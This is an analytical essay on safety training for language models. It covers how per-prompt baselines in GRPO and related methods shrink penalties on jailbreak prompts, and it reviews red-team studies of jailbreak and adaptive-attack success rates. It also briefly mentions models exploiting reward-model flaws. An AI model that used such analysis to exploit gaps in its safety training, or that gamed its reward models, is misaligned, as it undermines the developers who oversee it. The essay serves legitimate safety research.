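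The error also occurs on less extreme prompts. Yang and colleagues calculate that for groups of up to eight, if success rates below 25% are all equally likely, a mixed group understates the advantage more than 78% of the time. On prompts that the model usually handles well, it overstates the advantage instead. They also prove that a conditional error can remain when rewards are graded, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove it for correct answers.

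In the table, the lower weight on the safe answer comes almost entirely from the factor of (G − 1)/G, which a higher learning rate cancels, but the larger penalty on harmful answers remains. In this group, a harmful answer gets more than twelve times the penalty it would get with the true expected reward as the baseline. This should reassure anyone worried that baselines make the penalty for harm disappear, at least in mixed groups.

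In all-harmful groups, each harmful answer gets zero instead of −0.01, which offsets the error in mixed groups. With a leave-one-out average, a harmful answer to this prompt has a 6.8% chance of sharing its group with a safe one, and its average penalty in those cases is −0.147. Its average penalty over all groups is the product of the two, −0.01, which is the correct value. Yang and colleagues state that the bias exists only after conditioning on mixed groups and is zero over all groups.

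### Why the zeros are already in the average

One reply to this criticism is that the expected gradient already includes the groups that contribute nothing, as the two-answer example in the previous section showed. At a harm rate of 0.99, only 7.7% of groups of eight are mixed, but their average push on the harmful logit is −0.112, about 13 times the average over all groups. The 92% of groups that are all-harmful are therefore not an additional loss. The group average only changes the size and timing of the updates, which are large but occasional, with long stretches of none in between.

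The reply covers only the part of the update that comes from rewards. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus also act on all-harmful groups, and they can easily outweigh a reward-driven update this small. Removing the baseline would not fix this, because the expected update from the reward would be nearly as small.

### When uniform groups are discarded

The argument also assumes that uniform groups stay in the average. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. The effect on jailbreak prompts depends on what replaces the discarded groups.

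*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one version where the trainer keeps sampling answers to the same prompt until both kinds appear. Every prompt then contributes a mixed group, so the average no longer includes the zeros. The table applies this to the two-answer example, assuming the trainer draws whole groups of eight until one is mixed.

| Harm rate | Push, all groups counted | Push, mixed groups only | Increase | Answers sampled per mixed group |
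|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.219 | −0.220 | 1.01 times | 8 |
| 0.90 | −0.079 | −0.138 | 1.8 times | 14 |
| 0.99 | −0.0087 | −0.112 | 13 times | 104 |
| 0.999 | −0.0009 | −0.110 | 125 times | 1,003 |

The reply fails here because resampling multiplies each prompt's gradient by a different factor, so training no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. But this change gives jailbreak prompts more relative weight. A prompt with a harm rate of 0.99 normally gets about 1/25 of the training pressure of one with a harm rate of 0.5, but with resampling it gets about half.

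Resampling takes more computation. Even a trainer who stops as soon as the set contains both harmful and safe answers needs 1/(h(1 − h)) − 1 answers on average, where h is the harm rate. That is about 10 answers at a harm rate of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Bay and Yearick simulated resampling on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter and a starting difficulty taken from Big-Math. Resampling improved the hardest quarter of prompts faster than GRPO did, but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Because each artificial prompt had its own parameter, the simulation leaves out any effect that training on one prompt has on another.

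*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that discarding uniform groups multiplies the average penalty on a bad answer by 1/(1 − h^(G−1)), where h is the harm rate (the failure rate in the paper) and G is the group size. For groups of eight, that factor is 1.9 at a harm rate of 0.9 and about 15 at 0.99, while the average advantage of a good answer hardly changes. The paper concludes that training on hard prompts becomes a matter of avoiding sampled bad answers and makes too little use of the rare good ones.

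The formula is correct, but that conclusion does not follow from it. Discarding other groups does not change the advantages inside a mixed group, which always sum to zero, so the group's good answers still carry as much total weight as its bad ones. The average penalty per bad answer rises only because the average no longer includes bad answers with a penalty of zero.

Their experiments are more persuasive than their explanation. They doubled the advantage of correct answers in groups where fewer than half were correct. This raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 34.6% to 39.6% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 41.5% to 46.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Yang and colleagues tested a related change to GRPO that gives more weight to right answers on hard problems and less to wrong ones, and it raised the smaller model's average on five benchmarks from 46.5%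 to 48.7%. Extra weight on rare good answers seems to help in mathematics, but neither team tried the equivalent for safety, which would be extra weight on rare safe answers to jailbreak prompts.

In the other version of dynamic sampling, the trainer replaces discarded groups with groups from different prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training toward prompts of medium difficulty, because hard prompts mostly produce uniform groups. The batch does shift that way, since each time the trainer draws a prompt with a harm rate of 0.5, it has a 99% chance of keeping the group, compared with 8% for a prompt with a harm rate of 0.99.

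Discarding these groups affects safety pressure less than this suggests, because they would have contributed no reward-driven update anyway. If the replacements come from the same dataset in the same proportions, the expected reward-driven update grows by the same factor for every prompt, so jailbreaks keep their share of it. But discarding an all-harmful group also removes the entropy bonus that would have acted on it, along with the diversifying effect that Chen and colleagues describe.

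Jailbreak prompts make up a smaller share of each update if their replacements come from somewhere else, such as a pool of easier prompts or mathematics problems. Their share falls further if a trainer permanently removes any prompt that produces a uniform group. With groups of eight, a prompt with a harm rate of 0.99 would have a 92% chance of being removed the first time it was sampled, before the model had learned anything from it.

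## The case for measuring harm against a fixed standard

Supporters of a fixed standard say that harm shouldn't be judged against what a model usually does on a prompt. Working instructions for a nerve agent are equally dangerous whether a model gives them every time or once in a thousand attempts. But a per-prompt baseline can give a harmful answer a positive advantage if the prompt's other answers score worse.

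### When every sampled answer is harmful

The problem is easiest to see when one reward covers both helpfulness and safety. Suppose a developer sets

reward = helpfulness − 2 × harm

where helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 and harm is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. A jailbreak prompt then produces a group of four harmful answers.

| Harmful answer | Helpfulness | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
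| Complete working instructions | 0.9 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Instructions with a step missing | 0.6 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| Rough outline | 0.4 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| Garbled attempt | 0.1 | −1.9 | −0.4 |

The penalty lowers every reward and the group average by 2, so subtracting the average removes it. A penalty of 200 would give the same four advantages. The advantages reflect only differences in helpfulness, so the update makes the complete instructions more likely.

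The example assumes that all four answers get the same harm score. A graded score that rated the complete instructions as more harmful would shrink their advantage over the garbled attempt, and would reverse it if the gap in harm were more than half the gap in helpfulness.

Defenders of baselines can answer that the mixed reward is to blame. Suppose the model refuses 1% of the time, a refusal scores 0, and the four harmful answers share the other 99% equally. The true expected reward is then −1.485, so even a perfect baseline gives the complete instructions an advantage of +0.385. The refusal has a much larger advantage, +1.485, but because it is so rare, the expected update to its logit is less than a sixth of the update for the complete instructions. The complete instructions lose their positive advantage only when refusals make up more than about 27% of answers.

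Removing the baseline does not help on average. Every sampled harmful answer then gets a negative weight, but the weight for the complete instructions is closest to zero, so they still gain probability at the expense of the other three answers.

The same preference appears without any training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply a score of this kind to a frozen model. In one version they sample several answers and return the one with the highest value of r − λc, where r is helpfulness, c is harm and λ is the weight on harm. This procedure has no baseline, yet if all the samples are equally harmful, it returns the most useful one. They also derive the policy that maximizes the score when a penalty of strength β discourages drift from a reference model:

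π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( (r − λc) / β )

When two answers are equally harmful, their λc terms cancel, and the more useful answer gains on the other. With β = 0.4, the complete instructions gain a factor of 7.4 over the garbled attempt, whatever the value of λ. Raising λ does favor a refusal, which gains a factor of about 16 over the complete instructions when λ is 2 and about 190 when λ is 3.

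The baseline therefore does not create the preference for useful harmful answers. Developers who want training to ignore helpfulness once an answer is harmful have to build that into the reward or the training objective, as several methods try to do.

### A cost model with its own zero

A fixed standard needs a score with a meaningful zero, which ordinary preference models lack. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) obtain one by separating safety from helpfulness when they collect the data. Crowdworkers first label each answer safe or unsafe, where a safe answer must pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, self-harm and financial crime. They then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm.

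The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The harm rankings and the safety labels together train a cost model, C, which minimizes this loss for each pair of answers:

−log sigmoid( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log sigmoid( s₁ · C(y₁) ) − log sigmoid( s₂ · C(y₂) )

Here y₁ is the answer crowdworkers ranked as more harmful, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the cost of y₁ above that of y₂. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Adding a constant to every cost would leave the first term unchanged but alter the other two, so the safety labels fix the position of zero.

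Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the rankings can overwhelm the labels. If one safe answer is ranked as slightly more harmful than another, the ranking term pushes its cost up, possibly past zero, the border between safe and unsafe. They point out that K answers give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels, and calculate that about five answers are enough to push a safe answer past zero.

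Their calculation does not match the loss above, which applies the label terms once per pair, so the labels gain weight as fast as the comparisons do. Suppose every comparison pushes a safe answer's cost above that of another safe answer, whose cost is −0.9. With equal weighting, the best-fitting cost for the first answer is −0.45, which still counts as safe.

They also tested the cost models directly on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data. The original cost model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. A classifier they trained only on safe and unsafe labels marked 22 safe answers as unsafe and missed 8 unsafe ones. The original model's accuracy was therefore 58%, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues report for their cost models. Dai and colleagues also found the opposite in training, where the raw output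 of a safety classifier improved harmlessness much less than their combined cost model did. The two teams used different classifiers and data, so neither result settles which kind of cost model is better.

### A limit on average cost

Safe RLHF uses the cost model to set a limit. Training maximizes average helpfulness while keeping the average cost, over all prompts and answers, below a threshold. The threshold was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. A multiplier, λ, sets the weight on cost, and training adjusts it as it goes:

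ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − threshold)

The step size α was between 0.01 and 0.04. λ rises while the average cost is above the threshold, which gives safety more weight, and falls once the average drops below it, which shifts weight back to helpfulness.

The model's updates come from PPO, with separate advantages for helpfulness (A_R) and cost (A_C). Before any clipping, each token has the weight

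(A_R − λ · A_C) / (1 + λ)

Dai and colleagues estimate the reward and cost advantages with generalized advantage estimation, a standard method that compares what happened with a learned critic's predictions, so the cost advantage also has a baseline. They list a critic in their training settings but do not specify whether reward and cost have separate ones.

Suppose a cost model assigns +5 to harmful answers to a jailbreak prompt and −5 to safe ones, and the harm rate is 0.99. An accurate critic predicts a cost of 4.9, so a harmful answer has a cost advantage of only 0.1. The penalty shrinks just as it did in the opening example, on a scale ten times larger. The cost model's zero point doesn't affect the advantage, because adding 100 to every cost would also add 100 to the prediction.

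The zero still affects training through λ, since harmful answers raise the average cost. But λ is one number for the whole dataset. It gives more weight to existing differences in cost and cannot create one on a prompt where every sampled answer has the same cost. Dividing by 1 + λ also limits its effect. As λ rises from 1 to 9, the weight on cost advantages goes from 0.5 to 0.9, while the weight on helpfulness falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Most of the change comes from giving less weight to helpfulness, which does at least reduce the reward for the most useful harmful answer. In the four-answer example, that answer's helpfulness advantage of +0.4 would shrink to +0.04 at λ = 9.

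Three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of harmful answers on the team's evaluation prompts from 53.1% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.5%. The later rounds also added prompts that researchers had written to attack the current model. The team then compared Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight on harmlessness during training, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. These results support adjusting the trade-off during training, but they do not test the baseline.

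### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

A limit on the average harm score lets safe answers make up for harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, the answer to one prompt scores −10 and the answer to another scores +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

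A limit on average cost is especially likely to miss harm on jailbreak prompts because they may make up a small part of the training data. If 90% of answers are safe with a cost of −5 and the other 10% are successful jailbreaks with a cost of +10, the average is −3.5. That meets even the stricter limit in Safe RLHF, so λ, the weight on the cost, would fall while every jailbreak still worked.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces the cost C in the objective with max(C, 0). Safe answers then count as zero, however safe they are, so they cannot offset unsafe ones. The multiplier rises, up to a limit, whenever a batch contains an unsafe answer, and it never falls. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the threshold but whose answers were unsafe nearly half the time. Training with a limit on the average cost made the model no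 safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The table shows the share of safe answers, as judged by the Safe RLHF cost model and by GPT-4.

| Model and judge | Before safety training | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, cost model | 44.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | 23.7% | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, cost model | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
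| Llama 3.2-3B, GPT-4 | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |

The cost model also supplied the training signal, so its ratings probably make both methods look better than they are. The GPT-4 ratings mostly cover a different set of prompts, which may explain part of the gap between the judges. For Alpaca-7B, the team compared its own RePO run with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released. The Llama comparison is fairer because the team ran both methods from the same starting model, and RePO's lead there is about as large or larger.

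The Alpaca results also show low-cost answers offsetting unsafe ones in a finished model's average. Safe RLHF brought the average cost down to −12.5, far below zero, but the cost model still rated 9.4% of the answers unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues describe two later methods that address this averaging problem in other ways. One requires high confidence that the limit holds, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

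Pandit and colleagues keep the average but replace the moving multiplier with a constant. Their method maximizes

average helpfulness − λ · max(average cost − limit, 0)

In practice they compute the average cost over each batch. If it is above the limit, they include the cost term in the update with a fixed weight, 20 in their main settings. Otherwise they leave it out. Cost scores run from 0 to 1, and they treat 0.5 as the border between safe and unsafe. With a limit of 0.5, a batch with one jailbreak scoring 0.95 and three safe answers scoring 0.05 each has a mean of 0.275, so the jailbreak would incur no penalty.

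The method's formal guarantee has the same restriction. If λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of the helpfulness reward, the average cost of the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. The guarantee doesn't cover individual answers. The proof also assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward. Without that assumption, λ would have to be twice as large.

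The team tested its cost model and its objective separately on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 jailbreak prompts. Human evaluators and WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, judged the answers.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, human judges | Safe, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed weight | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Moving multiplier | 71.0% | 68.0% |
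| New classifier | Fixed weight | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Each change helped on its own, and the two together helped by more than the sum of their separate effects. The classifier may have had an advantage on this benchmark, because the team trained and tested it on a dataset that included 200 prompts modeled on JailbreakBench. The weight also needed tuning. In another experiment, a weight of 30 brought every answer into the safe region but made many of them much less helpful.

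Despite its name, this method fixes only the weight on the penalty, because Pandit and colleagues compute cost advantages with a critic, as Safe RLHF does. That weight, 20, multiplies the difference between an answer's cost and the critic's prediction, which is still close to zero for a typical answer to a prompt with a harm rate of 0.99. The gains on JailbreakBench therefore came with a per-prompt baseline in place.

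### How developers have combined the scores

Large developers have mostly built safety into the reward itself, and their designs differ in whether a harmful answer can be rewarded for being helpful.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) switched between two reward models. It used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the safety model scored the answer below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This removes the problem in the four-answer example, at least on tagged prompts. If four harmful answers had safety scores of 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.01, a per-prompt baseline would favor the first, the least harmful, regardless of how useful it was. That answer would still get a positive advantage even though it is harmful, but the update would push toward less harm.

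On untagged prompts, Meta used the safety score as the reward only when it was below 0.15, and otherwise used the helpfulness score. In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of unsafe answers. The two scores also share a scale, so a harmful answer with a safety score of 0.14 would get a higher reward than a safe but useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.05. Meta then whitened the rewards, which normally means shifting and rescaling them to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and trained with PPO, so the threshold was not the zero point of the final advantage.

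In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI added a safety score to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To get the safety score, they had a language model check whether simple statements were true of each answer, such as that it refuses, apologizes or is judgmental, and took a weighted sum of the results. They then used PPO to train on the total.

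They chose the weights by comparing answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the loss for each pair as

max( 0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer )

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. For a request that the model should refuse, this makes the rule score large enough to outweigh the helpfulness model's preference for a compliant answer. The method sets the gap between good and bad answers to a prompt, but not which score counts as zero, so subtracting a per-prompt baseline removes nothing that the weights were fitted to capture.

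The sum has the weakness of the mixed reward. If every sampled answer complies with a harmful request, the rule scores will be similar, and the helpfulness model's score may determine which answer gets a positive advantage. In the researchers' tests of overall behavior, the method's combined score for safety and usefulness was 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained only for helpfulness.

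*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a safety reward that starts from absolute labels. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe and trained a reward model to classify each answer on its own. It trained the helpfulness reward model on pairs of answers instead. Each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and its answers received only that set's reward. The safety reward model scored the reasoning along with the final answer, so harmful content in either could lower the score.

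GRPO's group average then removed the absolute level that the labels had supplied. The helpfulness reward did not apply to safety prompts, so it could not favor one harmful answer over another. But the total reward also included terms for correct formatting and for keeping the reasoning in the target language. If all the answers in a group were about equally unsafe, these terms could determine which ones training reinforced. DeepSeek used the general rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in this stage, because longer training against them risked teaching the model to exploit flaws in the reward models.

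On harmful prompts, Chen and colleagues' reward counts only the safety rating. Like the switch in Llama 2, this lets a developer stop rewarding harmful responses for being useful while keeping the per-prompt baseline.

### What dropping the cost critic would change

Safe RLHF applies its cost term to every answer, safe or harmful, so the cancellation proof covers it. Removing the cost critic would leave the expected update unchanged but make individual updates noisier. The same is true of Pandit and colleagues' method in any batch where the penalty is on.

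In RePO, Peng and colleagues keep a cost critic, and they note that an advantage only compares an answer with the average, so its sign does not show whether the answer is safe. They therefore sort answers by absolute cost. Every answer gets the helpfulness term, and unsafe answers also get the cost term.

This sorting breaks the cancellation, which requires the baseline to apply to every answer. With a baseline, most of the safety pressure on a jailbreak prompt comes from the large weight on rare safe answers, and RePO removes the cost part of that weight. Only the cost advantage of harmful answers remains, and it is close to zero when the critic is accurate.

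In the two-answer example, the harmful answer has a cost of +5 and the safe one has a cost of −5. The table shows the size of the effect, measured as the expected push on the harmful answer's logit from the cost term, before applying the multiplier.

| Harm rate | RePO with an accurate cost critic | RePO without a cost critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.81 | −0.45 |
| 0.50 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.45 |
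| 0.99 | −0.001 | −0.05 |

At a harm rate of 0.99, the critic removes about 98% of the pressure that the penalty on positive costs should produce. The helpfulness term can make this worse because it still gives a full-weight negative advantage to refusals that score below average for helpfulness.

This calculation assumes that the critic has learned the expected cost of each prompt. Peng and colleagues show that RePO works well overall on models that start out unsafe a little over half the time. Their comparisons do not isolate the critic or report results by harm rate, so they do not test the predicted loss of training pressure on the worst prompts. That prediction is the clearest case so far in which a per-prompt baseline would weaken the expected safety update itself.

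A separate cost model measures harm from a fixed zero point and lets developers control how much helpfulness they trade for safety. The per-prompt baseline remains unless they also remove the cost critic. Removing it changes the average safety pressure only when the penalty applies to some answers and not others.

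## How often models answer jailbreak prompts harmfully every time

Per-prompt baselines are a concern only if jailbreak prompts have harm rates close to 1, where the penalty for a harmful answer almost vanishes. At a harm rate of 0.01, a harmful answer has an advantage of −0.99, so the baseline removes only 1% of the penalty. At 0.5, the baseline removes half the penalty, but safety pressure is highest at that rate. A prompt can count as a jailbreak at any of these rates, since it only has to get a harmful answer some of the time.

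An average refusal rate doesn't show whether a model answers some prompts harmfully every time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests. Suppose the other 8.5% all got harmful answers. If these were spread evenly across prompts, each prompt would have a harm rate of 0.085, and a harmful answer would keep more than 90% of its penalty. If instead 8.5% of the prompts always got harmful answers and the rest never did, the baseline would cancel the whole penalty for every harmful answer.

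### Harm rates in training sets

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with a reward that marked each answer safe or unsafe. In half of their groups of eight answers, every answer was unsafe, which is the most direct evidence of harm rates near 1. They do not say which model or point in training this figure comes from.

A prompt with harm rate h produces an all-harmful group with probability h⁸, which is never more than h, so the average harm rate must have been at least 0.5. Prompts with harm rates of 0.8 or less produce all-harmful groups at most 17% of the time, so at least 40% of the prompts must have had harm rates above 0.8.

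The team's benchmark results are lower than this figure for some models. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 43% and 38% of prompts before safety training. Two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models gave harmful answers to 53% and 50%. The Qwen3 models could not have produced that many all-harmful groups on similar prompts, so the figure must come from a DeepSeek model, harder prompts or stricter scoring.

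Some evidence suggests that the prompts or scoring differed. After training with the team's full method, Qwen3-8B answered no more than 4% of prompts harmfully on any of three benchmarks. Yet its "safe rollout" rate, which the team defines as the percentage of safe responses to harmful prompts, was only 51%. The team does not explain this discrepancy, so the finding that half the groups contained only harmful responses may not apply to other training sets.

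Some trainers remove such prompts before training. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text. To avoid uniform groups, Han sampled four answers to each of 598 candidate prompts and kept only the 130 prompts that drew both harmful and safe answers.

The 468 discarded prompts include some that the model answered safely all four times and some that it answered harmfully all four times. Han does not give the split, and readers cannot work it out from the total. A filter like this would keep about 22% of prompts whether every candidate had a harm rate of 0.06 or 0.94. The discarded prompts would need little further training if the rate were 0.06, but they would be the ones that needed it most if the rate were 0.94.

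With four samples, the filter keeps a prompt 88% of the time at a harm rate of 0.5, 34% at 0.9 and 4% at 0.99, so the training set favors prompts with mid-range harm rates, where the baseline leaves a substantial penalty. The lower harm that Han reports after training is therefore weak evidence of how GRPO handles jailbreak prompts that nearly always succeed.

Latif and colleagues wanted 400 harmful requests that VibeThinker-3B answered unsafely and 400 that it answered safely. They sampled one answer to each of 1,067 candidates, and only 217 (20%) were unsafe, so they filled the other 583 of the 800 places with requests that had drawn a safe answer. One answer per request is enough to estimate the average harm rate, but not how the rate varies between requests. Because the average was about 0.2, at most about 23% of the candidates could have had harm rates above 0.9.

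Most of those candidates were plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. In a separate audit, the same team reworded the requests from the SORRY-Bench safety benchmark in 20 ways. The table shows the share of requests that each model fulfilled with the original wording and with the most effective rewording.

| Model | Original wording | Most effective rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 26.1% |
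| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 58.5% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 38.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking | 72.8% | 99.1% |

These models gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, so the percentages are the shares of requests answered harmfully, not how often a single prompt gets a harmful answer. But if Qwen3-1.7B complied equally often when its answers were sampled, at least 93% of its groups of eight answers would be entirely harmful on the most effective rewording. So it is easy to build jailbreak sets with harm rates near 1 for small open models. The result for GPT-5.5 is very different, and no single figure describes jailbreak prompts in general.

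### What repeated attempts reveal about the spread

Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, often involves many attempts at the same request. Comparing the success rate per attempt with the success rate after many attempts gives some indication of how harm rates vary across requests. If all requests are equally vulnerable, testers soon succeed on nearly all of them, even with a low success rate per attempt. If a few requests account for all the successes, further attempts barely increase the number of requests on which testers succeed.

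For example, Digital Applied (2026), in a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If this is a rate per attempt, the share of scenarios with at least one success could be anywhere from 0.41% to 56%, depending on how evenly the successes are spread. (These attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model reads, so the figure is not a harm rate for jailbreak prompts.)

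In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured success after up to 1,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. One automated attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 66.9% of requests within 200 attempts and 75.2% within 1,000. If every request had the same success rate per attempt, the 200-attempt result would imply a rate of about 0.55%, and the attack would have succeeded on 99.6% of requests within 1,000 attempts.

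Success rates per attempt must therefore differ widely between requests. A request that succeeds on just 0.5% of attempts has less than a 1% chance of failing all 1,000 attempts, so nearly all of the 24.8% that did fail every time must have had even lower rates. A second attack shows a similar pattern, with success rising from 83.3% after 200 attempts to 92.6% after 1,000.

These results are much less informative about prompts that models answer harmfully every time. A request that succeeds on 5% of attempts and one that succeeds on 99% will both almost certainly succeed at least once in 200 attempts. The attacks also generate a new prompt for each attempt, so a 50% success rate for a request could come from prompts that each work half the time, or from an even mix of prompts that always work and prompts that never do. Harm rates for individual prompts must vary at least as much as success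 rates for requests.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) estimated how widely harm rates vary across requests for five open models by sampling many answers to many altered versions of each harmful request. The rates per request were roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms followed a bell curve. The table converts the paper's fitted values into harm rates and adds the advantage of a harmful answer at the median rate.

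| Model | Median harm rate | Range for the middle two-thirds of requests | Advantage of a harmful answer at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | 0.49 | 0.35 to 0.67 | −0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.42 | −0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.10 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.08 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.07 | −0.99 |

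Biroli adjusted the strength of the alterations to give typical success rates of a few percent, which partly explains the low medians of the four instruction-tuned models. The spread across requests is more informative than the medians. Gemma's rates vary fairly little, while Llama's differ more than fortyfold across the middle two-thirds of requests. The base model, which had no instruction or safety training, has harm rates near the middle.

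Success rates varied more between requests under a stronger attack. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some harmful requests succeeded on nearly all of 100 draws, while many others succeeded rarely or never.

All of these estimates also depend on the judge that decides which answers are harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent each request repeatedly without changing it. The success rate was 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a Qwen3 model judged the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review. It is unclear from the study whether the extra successes from repeated sampling are real or partly incoherent answers that pass the check.

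Even a low rate of such errors matters when a prompt is sampled many times. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 1,000 safe answers. If a judge instead misses 5% of harmful answers, a prompt that always produces harmful answers will have a measured harm rate of about 0.95, and about a third of its groups of eight answers will appear to contain both safe and harmful ones.

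### Fixed prompt sets and renewed ones

A prompt's harm rate depends on both the prompt and the current model, so it changes during training. If a trainer reuses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, the harm rate on most of them should fall. In one of Han's runs, the harm rate was 3.2% over the last 20 of 80 steps, on prompts that had each drawn at least one harmful answer in four attempts before training. At that rate, a per-prompt baseline leaves 97% of the penalty for a harmful answer.

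Prompts with a harm rate near 1 may stay there during training, because the expected gradient away from harmful answers is so weak at that rate. Suppose each prompt has its own logits and training follows the expected gradient of the two-answer example in small steps. By the time a prompt that started at 0.9 has fallen to 0.1, one that started at 0.99 is still above 0.98. The average harm rate on a fixed set can therefore look low because the model has learned to refuse many of the prompts, even though a few have hardly changed. Since real prompts share the model's weights, training on the others could still lower the harm rate on many of these few, depending on how similar the prompts are.

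As training makes old jailbreaks fail, red-teamers look for new ones that work on the current model, which raises the rate of harmful answers again. OpenAI describes a program of internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation for GPT-6 Astra. If the prompts found in such a program are added to training, the model keeps training on prompts chosen because it answered them harmfully.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) suggests that this difference matters even for strong models. It covered 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated tries. These models would thus almost never answer harmfully on a training set made only of fixed disguises, but would do so more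 often on one drawn from successful adaptive attacks.

A prompt that succeeds once may still have a low harm rate. Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts with a harm rate of 0.01 and one with a rate of 0.99, once each. They should expect about 11 successes, ten of them from the low-rate prompts. To find the prompts that matter for the baseline question, they would have to sample each successful prompt again, or select for high success rates as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Super.

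Some searches rarely find prompts that a model answers harmfully nearly every time. Biroli's fitted model caps the success rate of any altered version of a request. For a typical request, the cap is about 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 0.16 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 0.12 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.07 for Gemma. Even at Gemma's cap, a harmful answer to a typical request would still receive a penalty of 0.93. His alterations were random, and attacks that adapt to the model's replies could reach higher rates.

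### Why scores of finished models cannot isolate the baseline

Comparing the jailbreak scores of finished models trained with different algorithms does not isolate the effect of per-prompt baselines, because the models also differ in their training data, rewards and filters. OpenAI credits Astra's higher refusal rate to new training techniques, but does not tie it to a change of baseline. The company also uses separate classifiers and other safeguards around the model, so a comparison of finished products would include their effects.

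Safeguards can change a score even when the underlying model is the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If it scored better than Mythos on those tasks, the reinforcement learning algorithm could not be the reason.

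Filters can also affect scores less visibly. On 21% of SORRY-Bench prompts, the provider blocked the request or GPT-5.5 returned nothing, and Latif and colleagues counted all of these as safe in their audit. The choice of judge made an even larger difference. The audit's main judge marked 3.4% of GPT-5.5's answers unsafe, while the benchmark's own judge judged that it fulfilled 17.0% of the requests.

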